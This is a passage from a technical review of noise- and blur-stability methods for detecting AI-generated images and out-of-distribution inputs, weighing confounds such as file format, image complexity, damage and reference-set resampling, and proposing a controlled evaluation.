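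However, the control is weak. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so 1,000 randomly chosen photographs include about one per category, and most of a picture's nearest neighbours will show something else. The distances may therefore depend more on what the picture shows than on where it came from.

File format is another possible explanation for RIGID's success. GenImage stores photographs as JPEGs, which discard fine detail, and generated images as PNGs, which preserve every pixel value. A detector could score well just by recognising traces of compression. He and colleagues blamed this problem for the inflated results of another detector, DIRE.

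Zhou and Wang corrected for the difference by saving every image as a JPEG at quality 95. At a noise strength of 0.05, this lowered RIGID's overall AUROC by only 0.010. The values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong remained below 0.5, at 0.400 and 0.436. Compressing all the images further, to quality 70 or 50, also made little difference. File format therefore explains neither RIGID's success at this noise level nor its reversal.

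The correction gives all images the same final compression but can't remove the earlier compression from the photographs, which have now been through JPEG twice. Zhou and Wang tested the other noise strengths only on the original files, so RIGID's best result, at 0.01, is uncorrected. Compression traces could matter more at that strength because the noise is less likely to mask them.

### Faces and newer generators

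In 2024, Tsai and colleagues had already found that RIGID failed on some sets of faces. Its AUROC was 0.287 for HeyGen, 0.416 for CollabDiff and 0.446 for Midjourney 6, although it averaged 0.735 over 16 generation and editing methods. Replacing the noise with a slight Gaussian blur raised the three low scores to 0.918, 0.970 and 0.787. But on GenImage's more varied pictures, blur reached only 0.539, compared with 0.812 for noise.

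Their detector, MINDER, measures how much noise and blur each change an image's features, and keeps the smaller change. An image therefore looks generated only if both change its features a lot. MINDER averaged 0.853 on the faces and 0.786 on GenImage, close to the score from the better disturbance alone in each case.

This combination didn't help on newer generators. Sonoda and Srinivasan (2026), in *Efficient Zero-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection*, tested both detectors on OpenFake, a collection of images from 34 generators, including GPT-image-1 and Imagen 4. RIGID and MINDER both averaged 0.536. RIGID scored below 0.5 for 14 of the 34 generators, and its score was 0.435 for Midjourney 6 but 0.636 for Midjourney 7. On Semi-Truth, a collection of AI-altered images, RIGID averaged 0.418 and scored below 0.5 for all five generators.

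In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026) saved all images as JPEGs and set the threshold to flag 5% of photographs. Random guessing would then catch 5% of generated images. RIGID caught 32.1% on GenImage but only 5.4% on Synthbuster, which contains images from nine generators. With DINOv3 as the encoder instead of DINOv2, it caught 26.6% on Synthbuster, so part of the failure was specific to DINOv2.

Results for RIGID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 differ between tests. On GenImage images, Zhou and Wang found an AUROC of 0.405, while Sonoda and Srinivasan found 0.596. Encoder size may be one reason. Zhou and Wang used the "base" version of DINOv2, while Pandey lists the "large" version as RIGID's published choice. When Tsai and colleagues moved from base to large, RIGID's average on ADM and VQDM rose from 0.850 to 0.926. But Pandey used the large version and still caught only 6% to 8% of images from latent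 diffusion models, the family that includes Stable Diffusion.

### Choosing an intermediate layer

In May 2026, Huang, Chen and colleagues kept RIGID's assumption but stopped relying on the final layer. Their paper, *Intermediate Representations Are Strong AI-Generated Image Detectors*, proposes comparing clean and disturbed images at every layer of an encoder and choosing the layer with the highest AUROC on labelled photographs and generated images. The encoder's weights stay fixed, but the method needs examples of generated images.

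With CLIP as the encoder, layer 13 of 24 was selected by a search on GenImage. The detector averaged 0.930 on that benchmark, compared with 0.813 for RIGID. The same layer also worked well on Forensics Small, which covers a much wider range of generators (4,803), with the detector scoring 0.891 and RIGID 0.638.

However, these results come from defocus blur, not random noise. Huang and colleagues repeated the search for other disturbances, some of which appear in the table.

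| Disturbance | Chosen layer | AUROC, GenImage | AUROC, Forensics Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 13 | 0.930 | 0.891 |
| Zoom blur | 13 | 0.909 | 0.863 |
| Impulse noise (random extreme pixel values) | 24 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Shot noise (varies with brightness) | 24 | 0.732 | 0.708 |
| Gaussian noise | 24 | 0.674 | 0.718 |

The search chose the final layer for all three kinds of noise, so the advantage of an intermediate layer doesn't extend to noise, the disturbance in the stability hypothesis. Huang and colleagues attribute that advantage to the greater variety of features in the middle of the network. This can't be the whole explanation, because the clean images have the same features whichever disturbance is applied.

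The search also looks only for a layer where generated images change more than photographs. It would never choose a layer where they always changed less, even though flipping the sign there would separate the groups perfectly. The high test results confirm that generated images change more under blur at layer 13, but the search doesn't test whether the opposite direction would have worked better for noise.

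Sonoda and Srinivasan's own detector suggests that noise sensitivity might distinguish photographs from generated images. They also read layer 13 of the same version of CLIP, but add only the fine-grained components of Gaussian noise. They assume that photographs change *more* than generated images. The detector's AUROC was 0.972 on GenImage, 0.881 on OpenFake and 0.841 on Semi-Truth. On GenImage, then, photographs are more stable than generated images at this layer under blur, but less stable under fine-grained noise. Familiarity alone can't explain both results, since the images and the encoder's training are the same.

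The encoder matters here too. Even at its best layer, Sonoda and Srinivasan's method averaged only 0.680 on OpenFake with DINOv2 and 0.502 with a small version of DINOv3.

### Profiling the responses of authentic photographs

The detector in *Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Mu, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) compares a picture's response to noise with the usual response of photographs. This part of the system, called perturbation response profiling, adds Gaussian noise, uniform noise and noise in a fine checkerboard pattern, one at a time. Each has a standard deviation of one grey level out of 255, well below the weakest noise in Zhou and Wang's audit.

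The method measures an image's response to noise as the cosine distance between its clean and noisy features at layer 12 of DINOv2. For each of three kinds of noise, it subtracts the median response of a set of authentic photographs and divides by the spread of their responses. It then averages the three results. For example, if the photographs have a median response of 0.0010 to Gaussian noise and a spread of 0.0002, an image with a response of 0.0016 scores 3 for that noise.

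This calibration puts the three responses on a common scale, but it can't correct a wrong assumption about whether generated images respond more or less strongly than photographs. Mu and colleagues treat only a large response as suspicious, so their method rates an image whose features barely change under noise as more authentic than a typical photograph.

They report results for profiling only as part of a detector that also measures a picture's distance from reference photographs and looks for unusual traces of camera noise and processing in small patches. The table shows the detector's average precision with and without profiling on their six benchmarks.

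| Benchmark | Without profiling | Full detector |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| ARForensics | 91.9% | 92.8% |
| QwenImageBench | 80.8% | 93.5% |
| EvalGEN | 86.4% | 98.8% |
| ForenSynths | 93.3% | 97.6% |
| AIGIBench | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| **Average** | **89.8%** | **95.4%** |

The large gains from profiling on QwenImageBench and EvalGEN are indirect evidence that the generated images there were usually less stable than photographs, as the detector assumes. The detector adds the profiling score with a fixed sign, so profiling would probably have made the results worse if generated images had usually been more stable. Profiling doesn't help everywhere, since it slightly worsened the results on GenImage.

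File format could account for part of the gains. Noise of one grey level is similar in size to the changes that light JPEG compression makes, and Mu and colleagues don't describe saving photographs and generated images in a common format for the main test. They tested heavily compressed images on ARForensics, where the full detector kept an average precision of about 90%, but profiling had added only 0.9 points on that benchmark before compression.

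Their results also show that photographs aren't a single kind of data. They used a mixture of photographs to set one threshold that should wrongly flag 5% of them. It flagged 2.2% of photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes and objects, but 7.9% from ImageNet and 9.1% from Open Images, which they hadn't used to build the detector. These figures are for the full detector, so they don't show how much of the difference comes from the noise responses.

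### Disturbing the weights instead of the image

*Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* introduces WePe (short for "weight perturbation"), a detector that adds random noise to the encoder's weights rather than to the picture. WePe runs the same picture through the original and perturbed versions of DINOv2 and compares the two sets of features by cosine similarity. As in RIGID, low similarity counts as a sign that the picture is generated.

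The method is based on epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge. Many settings of a network's weights may fit the training data about equally well. These settings should give similar results on images like the training data but may give different results on unfamiliar ones. Randomly changing the weights is a way to look for these differences that takes less computation than training several networks.

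WePe disturbs only the first 19 of DINOv2's 24 blocks, because changes to the last few can badly corrupt the features of photographs too. Its average AUROC on the nine ImageNet generators was 0.880, compared with 0.836 for RIGID. DiT was again the hardest generator to detect, at 0.771, and BigGAN the easiest, at 0.942. A second version, which fine-tunes the encoder on photographs and generated images to widen the gap between them, reached 0.956. That version learns the expected direction from labelled examples, so only the first version tests whether the direction arises without this training.

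All nine AUROCs for the first version were well above 0.5, which supports the assumed direction for disturbed weights. WePe also worked better on generators whose images lay further from photographs in DINOv2's feature space, as the OOD analogy predicts. The average AUROC also depended on the encoder: it was 0.728 with the smallest DINOv2, 0.880 with the large version, 0.849 with the largest, and 0.848 with CLIP.

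*Epistemic Uncertainty for Generated Image Detection* also presents a theorem that features are on average less sensitive to changes in the weights for natural images than for generated ones. This can't be true of every network trained on natural images. A model that computes $\phi(x)=\theta x$, with a single weight $\theta$, has a squared sensitivity to that weight of $x^2$, whatever its training data. If natural images have $x=2$ and generated images have $x=1$, the natural images are four times as sensitive. Which kind of image is more sensitive therefore depends on further properties of the network and the images, and the experiments are better evidence than the theorem that generated images are more sensitive.

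Disturbing the weights can also produce different results from disturbing the picture. One test simulated an attempt to evade detection by adding strong Gaussian noise to the generated images but not to the photographs. RIGID was vulnerable to this attack, while WePe withstood it. One explanation is that the noise makes the generated images even less like the encoder's training data. If so, WePe may be detecting the noise itself and could also flag a noisy photograph as generated.

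## What else can change a stability score?

An image's response to noise can depend on properties unrelated to its familiarity. A plain picture and a busy one may respond differently even if both are in-distribution, and so may a sharp photograph and a grainy copy of it. If an image's score is close to the threshold, its classification can also depend on which reference images the detector's builder collected.

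### Simple and busy pictures

Simplicity can badly mislead a detector, as research on likelihoods shows. Some generative models assign every picture a likelihood, which should be low for OOD pictures. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, trained such models on CIFAR-10 and found that pictures of a single flat colour received the highest likelihoods. Pictures of house numbers also received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 pictures, so likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.083 at detecting them.

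Serrà and colleagues varied complexity alone by averaging the pixels of random-noise images in ever larger blocks, until each image was one flat colour. None of these images resembled the training data, but their likelihood rose as they became simpler. The researchers also measured complexity by the size of each image file after lossless compression. Across their datasets, the correlation between compressed file size and likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. They concluded that compressed file size alone would detect OOD images about as well as likelihood does.

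Their correction subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per pixel value:

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x).$$

An image now looks OOD if a general-purpose compressor encodes it well compared with the trained model. For the Glow model, this raised the AUROC against house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950, and against CIFAR-100 from 0.582 to 0.736. For PixelCNN++, the AUROC against CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.526 to 0.535, so removing the bias doesn't guarantee good near-OOD detection.

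Diffusion models have a similar bias. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity strongly affects the parts of the likelihood estimate that come from low noise levels, where stability scores usually operate. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) studied a statistic meant to reveal whether a related kind of model had memorised an image, and found that it was low for simple images and high for complex ones. The bias also appears in molecular data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), the only OOD dataset that likelihoods misclassified as familiar consisted of low-complexity interactions.

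Visually busy images can still be easy for a model. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet often accurately reconstructs noisy textures, although it never trained on them.

None of these studies measured stability under noise, and an image's simplicity could raise or lower its stability score. If a channel responds only where local contrast exceeds some threshold, most positions in a plain picture stay at zero under weak noise and contribute no variance. If the active positions fluctuate independently, a picture with edges at half its positions has ten times the within-image variance of one with edges at 5% of them. The plain picture is then more stable, which fits Zhou and Wang's suggestion that smoothness stabilises Stable Diffusion's images.

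Suppose instead that a layer filters the picture linearly and divides the result by its spread across the image, much as normalisation layers do. Halving the picture's contrast then leaves its clean features unchanged but doubles the effect of the same weak pixel noise. The within-image variance quadruples, so the low-contrast copy looks less stable.

Complexity alone can't explain Javid and colleagues' sensitivity results for CIFAR-10 and house numbers, where the two AUROCs add up to 1.85. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) reports likelihood AUROCs for the same datasets of 0.105 with CIFAR-10 as ID and 0.980 with house numbers as ID. These add up to 1.085, close to the 1 expected of a score that ignores the training data.

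Complexity may still contribute to sensitivity. If file size separates these datasets about as well as likelihood does, a detector that flags small files would score about 0.9 with CIFAR-10 as ID. Sensitivity's score of 0.988 on that pair is therefore much less informative without the 0.861 from the reverse pair.

A more direct check is to plot the score against file size for ID images only. Bomatter and colleagues did this for likelihood, two detectors derived from it, and their own detector, SITN. SITN runs a generative model backwards to turn a picture into noise, then checks whether that noise looks like ordinary Gaussian noise. Of the four, only SITN showed no strong dependence on file size. Even so, it flagged some ID pictures with large plain backgrounds, because the model left traces of those backgrounds in the noise. A score can therefore depend only weakly on file size overall and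 still fail on particular kinds of simple picture.

If a stability score depends on file size, one could adapt the correction from *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, which divides the statistic by complexity raised to a fitted power $\beta$. With $\beta=1$, a picture that compresses to half the usual size should have half the usual within-image variance, so if its variance is average, it is twice as unstable as expected. The fit is unreliable for OOD pictures much simpler or busier than any ID picture. The correction can also lower the AUROC, because unusual complexity is sometimes a sign that a picture is OOD.

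### Damaged photographs of familiar subjects

A photograph can be unusual because of what it shows or because of its quality. Under OpenOOD's convention, a blurry photograph of a dog still counts as ID, so a detector that flags it makes a mistake. In *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification*, Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) instead expect a detector's confidence to fall steadily as they damage an ID image more heavily. Either convention can make sense, since a hospital may want to reject a blurred scan, while a photo-sorting program should probably still recognise a dog in a blurred photograph. Evaluators have to choose one before they can say whether a high score for a damaged photograph is right.

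Grain already in a photograph stays the same in every noise draw, so it doesn't directly add to the within-image variance, but it can move the picture to a place where the network is more sensitive. In the two-sheet model with noise of 0.5, damage that moves an ID picture from height 1 to height 0.3 raises its average uncertainty from 0.07 to about 0.31, close to the OOD value of 0.37.

Diffusion networks have a further problem because they receive the noise level as an input. If a photograph already contains independent grain with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the detector adds noise of the same strength, the combined standard deviation is about 0.113. The network still receives the value 0.08, so it treats some of the noise as part of the picture.

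Bomatter and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C, a standard set of damaged CIFAR-10 test images, to measure how strongly damage affects their detectors. The table shows AUROCs with clean CIFAR-10 images as the ID group.

| Compared with clean CIFAR-10 | Likelihood | SITN |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 with Gaussian blur | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 with altered contrast | 0.19 | 0.60 |
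| CIFAR-10 with JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The likelihood detector scores noisy CIFAR-10 pictures as less familiar than the clean originals and blurred ones as more familiar. This fits the complexity bias, since noise makes a file harder to compress and blur makes it easier. SITN avoids that reversal, but it separates compressed pictures of familiar subjects from clean ones far better than it separates faces from CIFAR-10 pictures. Bomatter and colleagues present SITN's average of 0.85 over all 19 kinds of damage as a strength, but it is a weakness if a blurry or compressed picture of a dog counts as in-distribution.

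Classifier scores can also move in the wrong direction. Xu-Darme and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the strength of the damage and the average score, which should be negative if damage lowers confidence. For plain confidence under Gaussian noise, it was −0.22 on CIFAR-10, +0.33 on CIFAR-100 and +0.71 on ImageNet, so noisier ImageNet pictures tended to receive more confident predictions. For a detector based on distance from the class averages in feature space, the correlation was −1.0 on all three datasets under noise, but between +0.41 and +0.98 under blur. A high correlation can reflect a small effect, because it shows the direction of the change but not its size.

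*HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) grouped test images by linking those whose features were close together at encoder layer 11 of a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Each test used 200 images, 20 from each class, and the results are averages over three samples.

| Damage at the highest severity | Accuracy | Clusters | Share of a class in its largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 33 | 0.87 |
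| Gaussian noise | 68.3% | 128 | 0.37 |
| Motion blur | 81.8% | 94 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 75.8% | 94 | 0.53 |
| JPEG compression | 80.0% | 89 | 0.56 |

Gaussian noise split the classes into many clusters. Athreya and Rosen say these clusters rarely mixed classes, since about 95% of images still belonged to the majority class of their cluster. But with 200 images in 128 clusters, at least 56 clusters must contain a single image and so can't mix classes. The high percentage is therefore weak evidence that the classes stayed apart.

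The result also doesn't directly measure within-image variance, which is what a stability score measures. Noise evidently moved the features of different dogs in different ways, but each dog appeared with only one draw of noise, so the test can't show whether a fresh draw would have moved the same dog's features differently.

The effect of noise also depends on the network. In a separate test with Gaussian noise of 0.1, Athreya and Rosen found that the transformer's clusters blurred only moderately and its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 91.5%. Under the same noise, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 89.5% to 63.0%.

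Even a modest share of damaged photographs can cause many false alarms. Suppose the threshold accepts 95% of clean ID images, but 200 of the next 1,000 ID photographs are grainy and half of those score above the threshold. The detector then flags about 140 ID photographs, 100 grainy and 40 clean, instead of the expected 50. Adding grainy photographs to the calibration set would correct the false-alarm rate, but it would also raise the threshold and let more OOD images through.

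### Redrawing the reference collection

In September 2026, Lee and Kang published a study showing which OOD verdicts are likely to change when the reference images are redrawn. Their main score is an image's distance from the nearest class average in a frozen network's feature space, with a penalty for images too close to the overall average. They redrew each class's reference images 200 times, with replacement.

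Leaving out the penalty, the standard deviation of the score is approximately

$$d\approx\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of reference images in the nearest class and $\sigma$ is how widely that class spreads along the line from its average to the test image. The full formula, with the penalty, explained 82% to 97% of the variation in their measurements. They also fitted the same ImageNet classes with 400 and then 100 reference images. The formula predicts that the standard deviation should double, and the median increase was a factor of 1.96.

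With a score $s$ and a threshold $t$, the chance that a new reference collection reverses the verdict is roughly

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|s-t|}{d}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. An image two standard deviations from the threshold has about a 2% chance of getting the opposite verdict, and an image half a standard deviation away has a 31% chance.

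Two images equally far from the threshold can therefore differ greatly in how secure their verdicts are. In one collection of skin-lesion images, the classes had between 80 and 4,693 reference images. If the smallest and largest classes are equally spread out, $d$ is about 7.7 times as large for the smallest. A margin of four standard deviations for the largest class is then only about half a standard deviation for the smallest.

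For distance scores, the images with the highest OOD scores tended to have the most reproducible verdicts. When Lee and Kang set aside the images with the largest Mahalanobis distances (distances that take the spread of the features into account), the remaining verdicts were less reproducible than when they set aside images at random. The margin divided by $d$ is a better guide to which verdicts might change than the score alone.

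Lee and Kang didn't test scores based on pixel noise, and their formula doesn't carry over directly. The raw within-image variance $T$ doesn't use reference images, so new ones change only the threshold, which shifts equally for every test image. If ID scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a 95% threshold estimated from 500 images has a standard error of about 0.09. An image 0.1 above the true threshold then has about a 15% chance of falling on the wrong side of the estimate. With 100 images, the chance is 32%.

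The random noise also adds uncertainty to the score. If fresh noise changes the image's score with a standard deviation of 0.3, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.09^2}\approx0.31$, and the chance of a wrong verdict rises to about 37% even with 500 calibration images. Averaging over more noise draws would reduce this uncertainty, but collecting more calibration images would hardly help.

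### A test that would isolate stability

A convincing test could use four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and faces. Each would serve in turn as the ID data, with the other three as OOD data, which gives twelve pairs. Before looking at any OOD image, the researchers would fix the layer, the noise level and the direction of the score, so that high within-image variance counts as a sign of OOD data in every pair.

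The way images are resized can change a detector's results. Bomatter and colleagues cite an experiment in which DiffPath separated CIFAR-10 from faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when its developers enlarged the smaller images, but 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Larger images should therefore be shrunk so that all images have the same size, and all should have the same file format.

Each image would go through the network 32 times, with fresh noise each time. The variance of the 32 pooled feature vectors would be the stability score, and the distance of their average from the in-distribution features would be a competing score. Both use the same network runs, so neither benefits from extra computation. A third score, the size of the losslessly compressed image file, needs no network.

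The researchers would then repeat the comparison on ID and OOD images matched by file size. If stability still separates the matched groups, the result doesn't come from complexity as the compressor measures it. Matching would discard many images for some pairs, so the researchers should report how many remain.

Scoring damaged images tests whether stability depends on an image's subject or its quality. The table shows the expected AUROC for a score that depends on only one of these, assuming that damage lowers stability.

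| Images compared (first group treated as ID) | Responds only to the subject | Responds only to damage |
|---|---|---|
| Clean ID, clean OOD | Above 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clean ID, damaged ID | 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Damaged ID, equally damaged OOD | Above 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Damaged ID, clean OOD | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |

Noise, blur and compression need separate results, since they can push a score in opposite directions and cancel out in an average.

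Averaging across dataset pairs can also hide a complete failure. Eleven AUROCs of 0.95 and one of 0.30 average almost 0.90. The report should therefore give all twelve values and name the worst. With 2,000 images in each group, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.009, small enough to tell a weak effect from guessing.

To find out how much of the variation in scores is due to chance, the researchers would redraw the noise ten times with the reference images fixed, then redraw the reference images ten times with the noise fixed. They could compare the scores as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compare detectors, by ranking them separately in each test setting and looking for a group that is statistically indistinguishable from the best. Ranking prevents a few easy pairs from dominating the comparison, but a score can rank first with an AUROC of 0.45 if the others do worse, so the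 researchers must report the AUROCs alongside the ranks.

The last comparison adds the stability score to the distance score with equal weight, after rescaling both on ID images. Stability might pass every other check and still be redundant if the distance score already detects the same images.
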